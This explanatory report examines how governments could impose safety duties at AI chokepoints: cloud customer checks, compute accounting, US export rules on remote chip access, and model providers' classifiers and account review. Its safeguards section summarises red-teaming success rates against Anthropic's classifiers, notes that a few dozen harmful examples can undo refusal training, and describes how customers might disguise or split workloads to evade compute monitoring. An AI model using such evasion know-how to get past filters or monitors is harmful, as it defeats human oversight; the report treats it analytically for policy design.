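# Mandating safety controls at AI compute and API chokepoints

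## The companies that control access to frontier AI, and what they could be made to do

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most people use them over the internet, through companies that rent out chips, run the models and relay requests. A stage of this supply that a few companies dominate is a chokepoint, where those companies can see or stop what many users do. Governments that want to keep AI from helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can try to police the users, of whom OpenAI alone has around a billion. They can also impose duties on the companies at the chokepoints, which are far fewer and easier to find.

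Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that a developer needs to train and run a model. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model, so most frontier developers keep their weights secret and give customers access only through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. The model provider is the company that develops the model and offers access to it. A host serves another company's model to customers, and a cloud provider rents out computing power in its data centres; one company can be both. Some developers instead publish their weights. Others can run these open-weight models without the developer, so controls at the developer's API do not reach them. An internet intermediary is a company that carries, stores or displays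 what others publish online, such as an access provider or a social media platform.

### The path of one request

Suppose a student types a question into a chemistry-tutoring app. The app's builder has no model of its own, so the app adds instructions to the question and sends both to a reseller, a company that offers many models through a single API. The reseller forwards the request to the model provider's own API or to a cloud marketplace that runs a copy of the model. Chips in a data centre compute the answer, which travels back the same way. Those chips often belong to another company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

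The usual position of each company on this path is as follows.

| Company | Whom it can identify | Request and answer | Volume of compute | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App builder | Its own users, if it asks who they are | Sees both | Its own usage only | A request or a user's account |
| Reseller | The app builder | Both pass through its systems | The traffic it forwards | A request or the app builder's access |
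| Host, such as a cloud marketplace | The account holder: app builder or reseller | Its software handles both; staff access depends on its terms | All use of the copies it runs | A request, an account, or a model on its marketplace |
| Model provider, on its own API | The account holder | Sees both, within its retention terms | All use of its API | A request, an account, or the model on its API |
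| Cloud provider renting chips to the model provider | The model provider | Normally neither | Chips, hours and network traffic | The model provider's rented capacity |

Companies further along the chain know less about who is asking, because each deals with the company before it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs a model marketplace called Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for an email enquiry to the account holder, which is the app builder or the reseller, when its systems detect possible abuse. AWS does not learn who the student is unless a company earlier in the chain passes on the name. A developer that deals directly with the public can ask for more. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists information that users provide "to establish your identity or age" among the data it collects, though separate terms may govern business customers of its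 API.

Prompts sent through a reseller of this kind reach more companies than the customer's name does. OpenRouter, one such reseller, tells users that prompts and responses pass through several parties, and that on some routes it or the provider may keep them to prevent abuse. Each provider has its own retention policy, so the records kept of two identical prompts can differ depending on which provider answered.

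Amazon Bedrock shows how much contracts determine who can read prompts and outputs. Under AWS's *Data protection*, as it stood in early June 2026, model providers delivered their models to AWS, which copied them into accounts that only AWS controlled. Providers could not enter those accounts or see the prompts and outputs, so a developer selling through Bedrock depended on Amazon to notice misuse of the developer's model. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, and InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted it on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review.

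By October the arrangement had changed again. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps and reviews customers' traffic itself and shares none of it with Anthropic. A customer that refuses retention gets an error message. For Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and its staff may read what a classifier has flagged. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, and it exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from that rule. It retains nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The companies changed who may read customers' traffic twice within a few months by changing terms and settings, so how that access is divided between host and model provider is a choice that a government could also try to influence.

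Microsoft divides the work differently for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, by the Microsoft employee Singh (2025), explains that Microsoft keeps prompts and answers from OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and that OpenAI has no access to them. Microsoft also lets some managed customers apply for modified monitoring. The roles are nearly reversed for Anthropic's models, at least according to a Microsoft Learn forum answer that cites the company's documentation: Anthropic runs the model and processes the text, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. Under that arrangement, an investigator would need records from both companies to connect a dangerous request with a named customer.

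A company at the bottom of the chain, which only rents out chips, does not normally read what its customers compute. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists what the company can still observe: how many chips a customer uses and of what type, when the customer uses them, and how much internet traffic flows through the cluster. A cluster that answers users' requests needs constant internet traffic, whereas one that trains a model typically draws on data stored locally. The cloud provider can therefore often tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users, but not whether a user's chemistry question is harmless or dangerous.

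### Why so few companies hold these positions

The concentration begins in the chip supply chain. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins write in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that Nvidia leads the design of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC dominates their manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

Renting out the finished chips is only slightly less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026. AWS had 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Together, these three American companies had 61% of a market worth $168 billion a quarter. Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4% each. A year earlier, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the leading three at 63%, so their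 combined share fell slightly while the market grew by 55%.

These shares cover all cloud services, and AI accounts for only about a third of the total, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Ownership of AI chips is a closer measure of who could control AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to its estimate in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

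There is no agreed count of frontier developers because there is no agreed threshold for the frontier. Epoch AI tracks five leading developers and measures their computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2023. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The estimates are uncertain (DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), and the five include no Chinese developer. Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so a rule that applied only to them would miss most of it, including whatever other companies do with open-weight models.

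Cost explains much of this. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, and few companies can match that. Lehdonvirta and colleagues add that a large cluster pays for itself only if it stays busy, which favours a shared facility over many private ones. Developers can also send training work to distant data centres with little loss of performance. Cloud providers therefore built their strongest clusters in the United States, where the first big developers were, and later demand from elsewhere went there too.

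The boundaries between the stages are becoming less clear, however. Anthropic and SpaceX, which has absorbed the AI developer xAI, both first entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud companies in the third quarter of 2026, and SpaceX now rents computing capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google. Amazon supplies Anthropic with chips and also sells access to Anthropic's models. If a law sets one duty for "cloud providers" and another for "model providers", both will apply to several of the largest companies.

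Location also matters, because a state can most easily enforce its rules on machines on its own soil. Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first attempt to map the physical locations of public cloud computing for AI. They used the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, to list every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres near a particular city, as of October 2023. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI runs. China had 27 of these GPU regions, the United States had 22, and the other 52 were elsewhere. Only nine regions offered the H100, then the strongest chip for common training work, with eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

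The study uses this census to divide countries into three groups. Seventeen, the "Compute North", have chips suited to training and could in principle demand an audit before training starts. Thirteen, the "Compute South", have only older chips, better suited to running finished models, and could at most decide which systems run locally. The rest, the "Compute Desert", have no public cloud computing for AI and so can do neither. The census is now three years old. It also counts regions rather than chips, and leaves out private clusters and Google's own AI processors, so it is better evidence for the broad division than for the rank of any one country. The study also points out that cloud providers must obey the laws of their home countries, so control does not depend on location alone.

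### What a government might require

Companies could be required to identify their customers. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a company establishes who a customer is, and often who owns it, before serving it. Any company with account holders can do this, but the check identifies only its direct customers. A cloud provider would identify an AI developer, while an app builder could identify the app's users. Heim and colleagues, who argue for regulation through cloud providers, would apply the check only to direct purchasers of large amounts of computing power, which they think would impose almost no privacy burden on consumers.

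A duty to record and report use can require very different things of different companies. A company that rents out chips could report chip-hours and unusually large clusters without opening any customer's files. A host or a model provider would probably need to record prompts for its records to be useful, and every additional store of prompts is another place from which they can leak. AWS already keeps such records for some models under its own terms, and it may report apparent child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports.

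Blocking particular requests requires the most knowledge, because the company must assess the text before the user receives the answer. Only companies that handle the text can do this, typically with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A cloud provider that can monitor only chips and traffic could not comply unless it gained access to its tenants' data, which would be a much larger change than adding a filter.

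A company can cut off a customer without reading any of the customer's traffic. AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock, and a company that rents out chips could shut out a developer entirely, along with all that developer's lawful users. Withdrawing a model is harder than cutting off a customer if copies of the model run in several places. A model provider can switch off its own API immediately, but a copy on Bedrock sits in accounts that only Amazon controls, so an order to withdraw the model would have to bind the host as well. No company can recall a model's weights once they are public.

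Each of these duties can also be broad or specific, which matters most for blocking. A broad duty might require a company to take reasonable measures to stop its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but let the company choose the means. The company might train the model to refuse, run a classifier, restrict certain topics to vetted laboratories, or combine all of these, and it can change its safeguards when attackers find a way around them. A regulator has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which is difficult without tests and access to internal records.

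Alternatively, a government may require a specific filter. It might order every host to run a named classifier on all requests, or to refuse any question about the agents on an official list. An inspector can easily check whether such a filter is running. But the government then decides what the filter should block, so it shares responsibility for false positives, which are harmless requests that the filter blocks, such as a student's question about how a nerve agent affects the body. It must also update the specification as models and methods of evasion change. Even then, a provider could fully meet its duty by installing the required filter and still run a dangerous service.

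## Customer checks and compute limits at cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers could help AI regulators without reading their customers' data, much as banks help governments detect money laundering.

"Governing Through the Cloud" proposes four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they would protect model weights and training data from theft. As record keepers, they would log how much compute each customer used, which would help investigators trace a harmful model to its developer. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and compare what customers report with what the hardware shows. As enforcers, they would refuse, limit or cut off service to customers that break the rules. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, and one developer claims to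 have trained only several small models. Its cloud provider could check the claim against its usage records and report a mismatch to the regulator.

Cloud providers already log chip-hours for billing and can close accounts. Heim and colleagues judge the providers' security adequate against opportunistic thieves but not against state-backed hackers. Providers also cannot shut down one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running, because they would have to inspect the customer's code or data to find it.

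Verification begins with the customer's identity. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for cloud providers that drew on lessons from the financial sector, and the 2024 paper builds on it. The checks would apply only to customers whose compute use exceeds a threshold. Providers already hold names, payment details, tax numbers and IP addresses, but a customer can fake much of this. For a customer that wants thousands of chips, a provider could do what banks call enhanced due diligence, by commissioning a report on the company and tracing its beneficial owners, the people or firms that ultimately own or control it. Thorough checks look affordable because so few customers rent on this scale, but they would still be hard to carry out on a well-funded group that hides behind a respectable front company.

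### What billing and network records show

A provider can most simply estimate a customer's total compute from the bill alone. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the rental time, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the work actually achieves. The result is in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation uses about 10^25 FLOP.

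That total covers everything the customer did in the month, whether training one large model, training twenty small ones or answering users' questions. It therefore sets an upper limit on the size of any single training run, but does not show that one took place. For a more accurate figure, the provider can read the chips' built-in counters, which record the instructions executed, or measure power draw, although power draw is not proportional to useful work.

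A provider has to examine how its machines behave to tell training from other work. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular exchanges between machines and little traffic to the outside internet. Cloud providers told them in six interviews that they often already collect such measurements to improve their services. The table, based on the same paper, lists what each kind of record can show.

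| What the provider can record | What it suggests | How a customer could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, IP addresses | Who the customer is | Use false or borrowed identities |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most compute the customer can have used | Hardly at all, since the provider allocates the chips itself |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Whether machines share one job, and what kind of job | Alter the job, usually at a cost in efficiency |
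| Activity of chip cores and memory | The same, more precisely | Alter the job, usually at a cost in efficiency |
| Code and training data | What the model is and what it learned from | Not applicable: providers do not normally inspect these |

Heim and colleagues would combine these records with the customer's account of its work. A provider would first list the few hardware configurations it offers that are large enough for frontier training. Anyone renting one would have to pass an identity check and declare what the chips were for. Software would then compare the declaration with the records, and staff would follow up doubtful cases. This is more realistic than a fully automatic detector, because the provider can ask for an explanation before it reports anyone.

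### Where inference fails

Researchers have built classifiers that identify workloads with 95% accuracy, but under easier conditions than a cloud provider would face. The result comes from AI jobs across ten model architectures in the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues point out that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, so their data were more uniform than a cloud provider's would be. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If a provider screened 2,000 large jobs, including ten reportable training runs, it would wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs.

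The patterns also change as training methods change. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many trial answers and learns from those that score well, so one training run can alternate between work that resembles serving users and work that resembles ordinary training. A classifier built on the training runs of 2024 would need regular retraining to stay accurate.

Some customers will disguise their work. They can use unusual number formats, send misleading traffic to outside networks or leave chips partly idle. Each method wastes capacity, and Heim and colleagues suggest this waste might deter a company whose training run costs tens of millions of dollars. It is less likely to deter a government that badly wants the model.

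Encryption limits what a provider can learn about a customer's code and data. Recent chips, including the H100, offer a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that hides both even from the owner of the machine. The provider can still estimate total compute from the number of chips, the hours and the power draw, but it cannot see which model is running or what data the model was trained on. The same hardware might eventually help regulators by certifying a single fact, such as that the customer ran a required safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues describe such uses as not yet fully validated in practice.

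Customers can also divide a job between providers. A single provider can add up usage across its own data centres fairly easily, but it can't see what its competitors' customers do. Banks face the same problem with "structuring", in which criminals break a large payment into several small ones to stay below a reporting limit. Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold just above today's largest models makes splitting impractical, because each new generation needs about ten times more compute and a developer would therefore have to spread its training run over more than ten large providers.

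That answer holds only for a run far above the threshold. A developer whose run exceeds the limit by a fifth can stay under it by splitting the run between two providers, and as training methods improve, more of the dangerous models will probably fall near or below any fixed limit. The paper's other remedies are more durable. Providers could share limited information about large customers, subject to competition law. They could also record how fast a customer computes as well as the total, because a customer with very fast access could complete a large run in stages under several accounts.

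The scheme is weakest where the developer owns the data centre or has a close partnership with the provider. A company that checks its own training runs has little reason to report itself. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspection, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for cloud providers.

### Two American attempts at customer checks

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, drafted customer checks for American cloud providers. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Heim and colleagues, this duty extended to beneficial owners and to foreign resellers of American cloud services. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained very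 large models. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which called for these reports, set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

The draft was broader than Heim and colleagues' scheme in that it covered every foreign customer, however small. Critics objected that this would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and the competitiveness of American providers. The draft was also narrower, because it relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners and so left out American customers. An American developer could have trained the same model as a foreign one without any check by its cloud provider, although the executive order separately required such developers to report their large training runs.

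BIS appears never to have finalized the draft rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports. The identity checks were based on a separate order he had signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not by itself end that part of the plan.

California came closer to requiring checks on domestic customers. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier-model safety bill, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill's cloud provisions applied to operators of computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly that of 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on numerical precision. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer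 intended to train such a model. The operator also had to log the IP addresses the customer used for access, keep its records for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was running.

SB 1047 gave cloud providers three of the roles that Heim and colleagues describe: record keeper, verifier and, through the shutdown capability, enforcer. It did not tell them to inspect code or prompts. Providers had to assess whether a customer would train a very large model, and the bill left it to the developer to assess whether the model would be good at designing weapons.

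### The export rule of November 2026

Export controls have become the main American limit on who can use advanced chips. Since October 2022, BIS has required a licence to export the strongest AI chips to China. A 2023 rule extended the requirement to chips sent elsewhere for companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement covers these companies' subsidiaries abroad.

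Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently still rent time on them in data centres outside China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served this demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the Biden administration's attempt to manage the spread of chips worldwide. It widened the licence requirement for chips, divided countries into tiers and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took another eighteen months to rescind it formally.

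The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaces the country tiers and the control on model weights with a licence requirement that depends on who rents the computing power. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies from listed countries. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Macau and 24 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran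 and North Korea. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It is roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned.

If a data centre in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company, the data centre's supplier needs a licence for its next shipment there. Neither Norway nor Ireland is on the list, but the parent company is headquartered in China and the rental exceeds the threshold. The supplier seems to need the licence even if the new servers are for other customers, because the requirement applies to the data centre where the chips will go. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider keeping computing power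 for such customers separate from the rest.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one system. It is less clear whether it applies to each customer separately or to several customers combined. Katten describes the limit as applying to the power supplied to one company, whereas Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) both refer to companies in the plural. If customers are combined, ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold at one data centre.

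The rule also covers indirect use. A licence may be necessary if the data centre's customer comes from an unlisted country but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The data centre therefore needs to know about its customer's customers, which is information that companies tend to lose as a request passes from one to the next.

#### Ownership checks and presumed knowledge

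Suppliers cannot avoid the requirement by not asking questions. BIS expects them to obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre carries out on its customers, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. These checks cover more than the requirement's trigger, which is where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. The records would have to include a Chinese minority shareholder in a French company, for example, but that shareholding alone would not trigger the requirement.

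If a data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier may rebut the presumption, since National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the missing information as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before it ships. In practice, this makes chip and server suppliers responsible for whether data centres perform KYC checks. BIS does not have to supervise every data centre abroad if each one must satisfy its supplier to get more chips.

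The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts providing computing power above the threshold to a company from a listed country, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even if the current operator had no part in the original purchase. Suppliers must warn recipients of this in writing when they ship without a licence. The obligation still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

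#### The transition and the exemptions

Data centres that already supplied computing power above the threshold to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS will decide applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy of generally presuming refusal for direct sales to listed countries. The rule therefore allows these rentals with a licence, and its effect will depend heavily on how many licences BIS grants.

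Computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, needs no licence if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content, such as text, images or software, do not qualify. Katten found an apparent contradiction in the rule. According to its introduction, data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, while the exemption in the regulation itself suggests that they need none.

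A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will reach prohibited users. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. The exemption for American recipients does not apply to the remote access requirement, so an American cloud provider needs a licence to rent chips in a Japanese data centre to a Chinese company.

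### How much computing power the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of about 750. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 are enough.

What could a customer train with that? Assume 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation:

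- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
- 760 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second
- 10^25 FLOP ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 385 days

European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the figure used in this calculation. A customer just below the BIS threshold would need about a year to train such a model, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations in the 2023 executive order. Efficient training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve both times. Newer chips would not change the result much, because the limit is on total processing power and a customer could rent fewer of them before reaching it.

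The threshold is therefore very low by the standards of frontier AI. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 is about 2,300 times higher. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, widely regarded as strict, would have let companies export more than twice this amount in a low-volume order without a licence. BIS says it wants to stop companies from listed countries using American chips to train advanced models, but a limit of 760 H100s also affects companies that only adapt existing models or run them for users.

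Because the threshold applies to capacity rather than total use over time, a customer gains nothing by breaking its work into short rentals. Splitting the work across sites is more likely to avoid the threshold. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, none of which would exceed the threshold on its own. If the company then connected the sites to train one model, BIS could argue that they had become linked data centres. That argument would be harder to make if the company ran ten separate projects, and each operator might not know about the other nine.

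### The dispute over the bureau's authority

Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technical information sent abroad. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these. BIS used to advise that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). WilmerHale says the new rule appears to expand the bureau's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and doubts whether the statute supports all of it.

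A bill in Congress strengthens that doubt. The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS lobbied for, would extend the 2018 statute to remote access through cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale published its analysis. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS's support suggests that it saw a gap in its powers, although an agency may also back a bill to settle any dispute over a power it already has.

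BIS has a reasonable answer for new shipments. The licence requirement applies to physical chips that cross a border, and export law has long made permission depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. On this view, BIS regulates the sale of a chip to Norway, and the chip's rental to a Chinese company is only the reason for objecting to the sale.

The answer is less convincing for chips already in place. No one ships anything when a data centre accepts a new Chinese customer, so BIS has to describe the change of use as a transfer within the country. The answer is even less convincing for data centres that served such customers before 19 November, because neither the chips nor their use has changed. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would release them from.

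BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, namely those where a company from a listed country is the only remote user of a data centre's computing power or uses more than half of it. It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many operators in Southeast Asia had apparently believed such rentals were lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, unusually, with writing the new rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

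### No duty to look for dangerous use

The November rule controls who uses compute and how much they use. It does not require a data centre to find out whether a customer is working on a biological weapon. A supplier or operator must know something about the work in only a few cases, such as when a customer claims the exemption for recommender systems or trains models for someone else. Even then, it must know what kind of system is involved and whom the system serves, not whether it is dangerous.

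No American cloud rule now in force appears to fill that gap. The 2024 draft would have focused on foreign customers' identities and large training runs, and SB 1047 would have added domestic customers, but neither took effect. Older export rules forbid a supplier from assisting certain foreign weapons programmes if it knows or has reason to suspect that it is doing so, but they do not require it to search its customers' work.

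The new licence requirement applies to chips in overseas data centres, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents them in Virginia. The 2024 draft would have required the provider to identify such a customer. The new rule also does not cover customers from unlisted countries, wherever they rent. A London company with no ties to a listed country could rent 10,000 H100s in a Norwegian data centre and train a model to design pathogens, and the operator would have no reason under the American export rule to ask what the chips were for.

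## Filters and monitoring at the model's API

Model providers handle the prompts and answers, so they can look for dangerous use directly. They already filter and monitor this text, largely under their own policies. The table lists their controls in the order they usually act on a request. The last control, vetted access, changes how strictly the others apply.

| Control | What it needs | What the provider has to store |
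|---|---|---|
| Account check | Contact and payment details, sometimes proof of identity | The account record |
| Input classifier | The whole prompt | Nothing after the decision |
| Trained refusal | The prompt, which the model receives anyway | Nothing |
| Output classifier | The answer as the model writes it, ideally with the prompt | Nothing after the decision |
| Account review | Many requests from the same account | Prompts and answers, often for 30 days |
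| Vetted access | Evidence of who the customer is and what work it does | The application and the decision on it |

### From the account check to the answer

A provider can ask a new customer for anything from an email address to a passport. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among the industry body's members, which are large developers, suggests identity checks strong enough to stop one person from opening many accounts, at least where customers get a less restricted model. But these checks establish only the details that the provider asks for. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a US government order barred foreign nationals from the model in June 2026, the company suspended it for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

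Next, a safety classifier checks the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. It might permit explanations of household chemicals and forbid advice on acquiring restricted ones. A language model then writes example prompts and answers for each subject, and Anthropic uses them to train a smaller model to score new text for harmfulness. To cover a new danger, staff add it to the list and generate more examples. A regulator could read such a list or dictate part of it, but would still have to test the classifier, because it may not follow the list exactly.

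If the prompt passes, the model may still decline to answer. Developers train models on examples of good refusals and reward suitable answers, and the resulting behaviour remains when the weights are copied or moved. Refusal training is weak against deliberate evasion. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of attacks from a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against a model with it. An input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because attackers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the filters. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples can be enough for an attacker who can train a model further to undo its refusal training.

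The output classifier scores the answer token by token as the model writes it (a token is a word or part of a word). If the score crosses a limit, the provider cuts the answer off, but it can't take back what the user has already read. The classifier's connection to the rest of the system therefore matters as much as its accuracy. During Anthropic's 2025 exercise, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

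### Reviewing an account over time

A filter that judges one request at a time lets an attacker keep trying. Suppose it catches 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which improves their odds. However, dozens of blocked requests from one account are easy to notice if the provider logs them.

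JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes Anthropic as saying that it stores traffic because its strongest models need safeguards that analyse usage stored over a period. Some attempts at evasion and some state-sponsored misuse, the company says, become visible only across many requests. Software does most of this review. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, authorised employees also read content that the automated system has flagged but cannot judge with enough confidence. The Frontier Model Forum considers people better than software at borderline cases but slow, and notes that letting them read customers' text reduces privacy.

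The 30-day data retention rule that Bedrock customers had to accept for Fable 5 in June 2026 also covered Anthropic's own services, other companies' clouds and Mythos 5, the model's less restricted counterpart. According to the software firm Lushbinary, Anthropic promised not to train on the data, to log all human access to it and to delete it after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal obligation required longer storage.

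Business customers objected to the data retention rule. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the rule made it hard for them to use the models with sensitive information, and that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no prompts or answers. In September, Anthropic announced a replacement, which it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The system uses cloud storage controlled by the customer to hold the data needed to detect misuse. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn, and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready.

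Anthropic can still filter those customers' requests as they arrive, but it presumably has no stored traffic to review. The customers are probably established businesses and so less likely to be attackers, although a thief or an employee could misuse their accounts. The company called retention essential in June and, under commercial pressure, waived it for some customers within three months. A legal duty on all providers would remove that pressure, but it would also force hospitals and banks to leave copies of confidential text with someone. Keeping the records under the customer's control might ease that conflict, though a regulator would want to know whether a customer under investigation could alter or delete them.

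### Fewer restrictions for vetted users

Some requests are dangerous from one person and routine from another, and the text alone doesn't show which. In its description of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as testing a company's defences by breaking into them, which is ordinary work for a security professional with permission and a crime without it.
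- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding software flaws that other tools can already find, which the classifiers allow in many cases but still often block.
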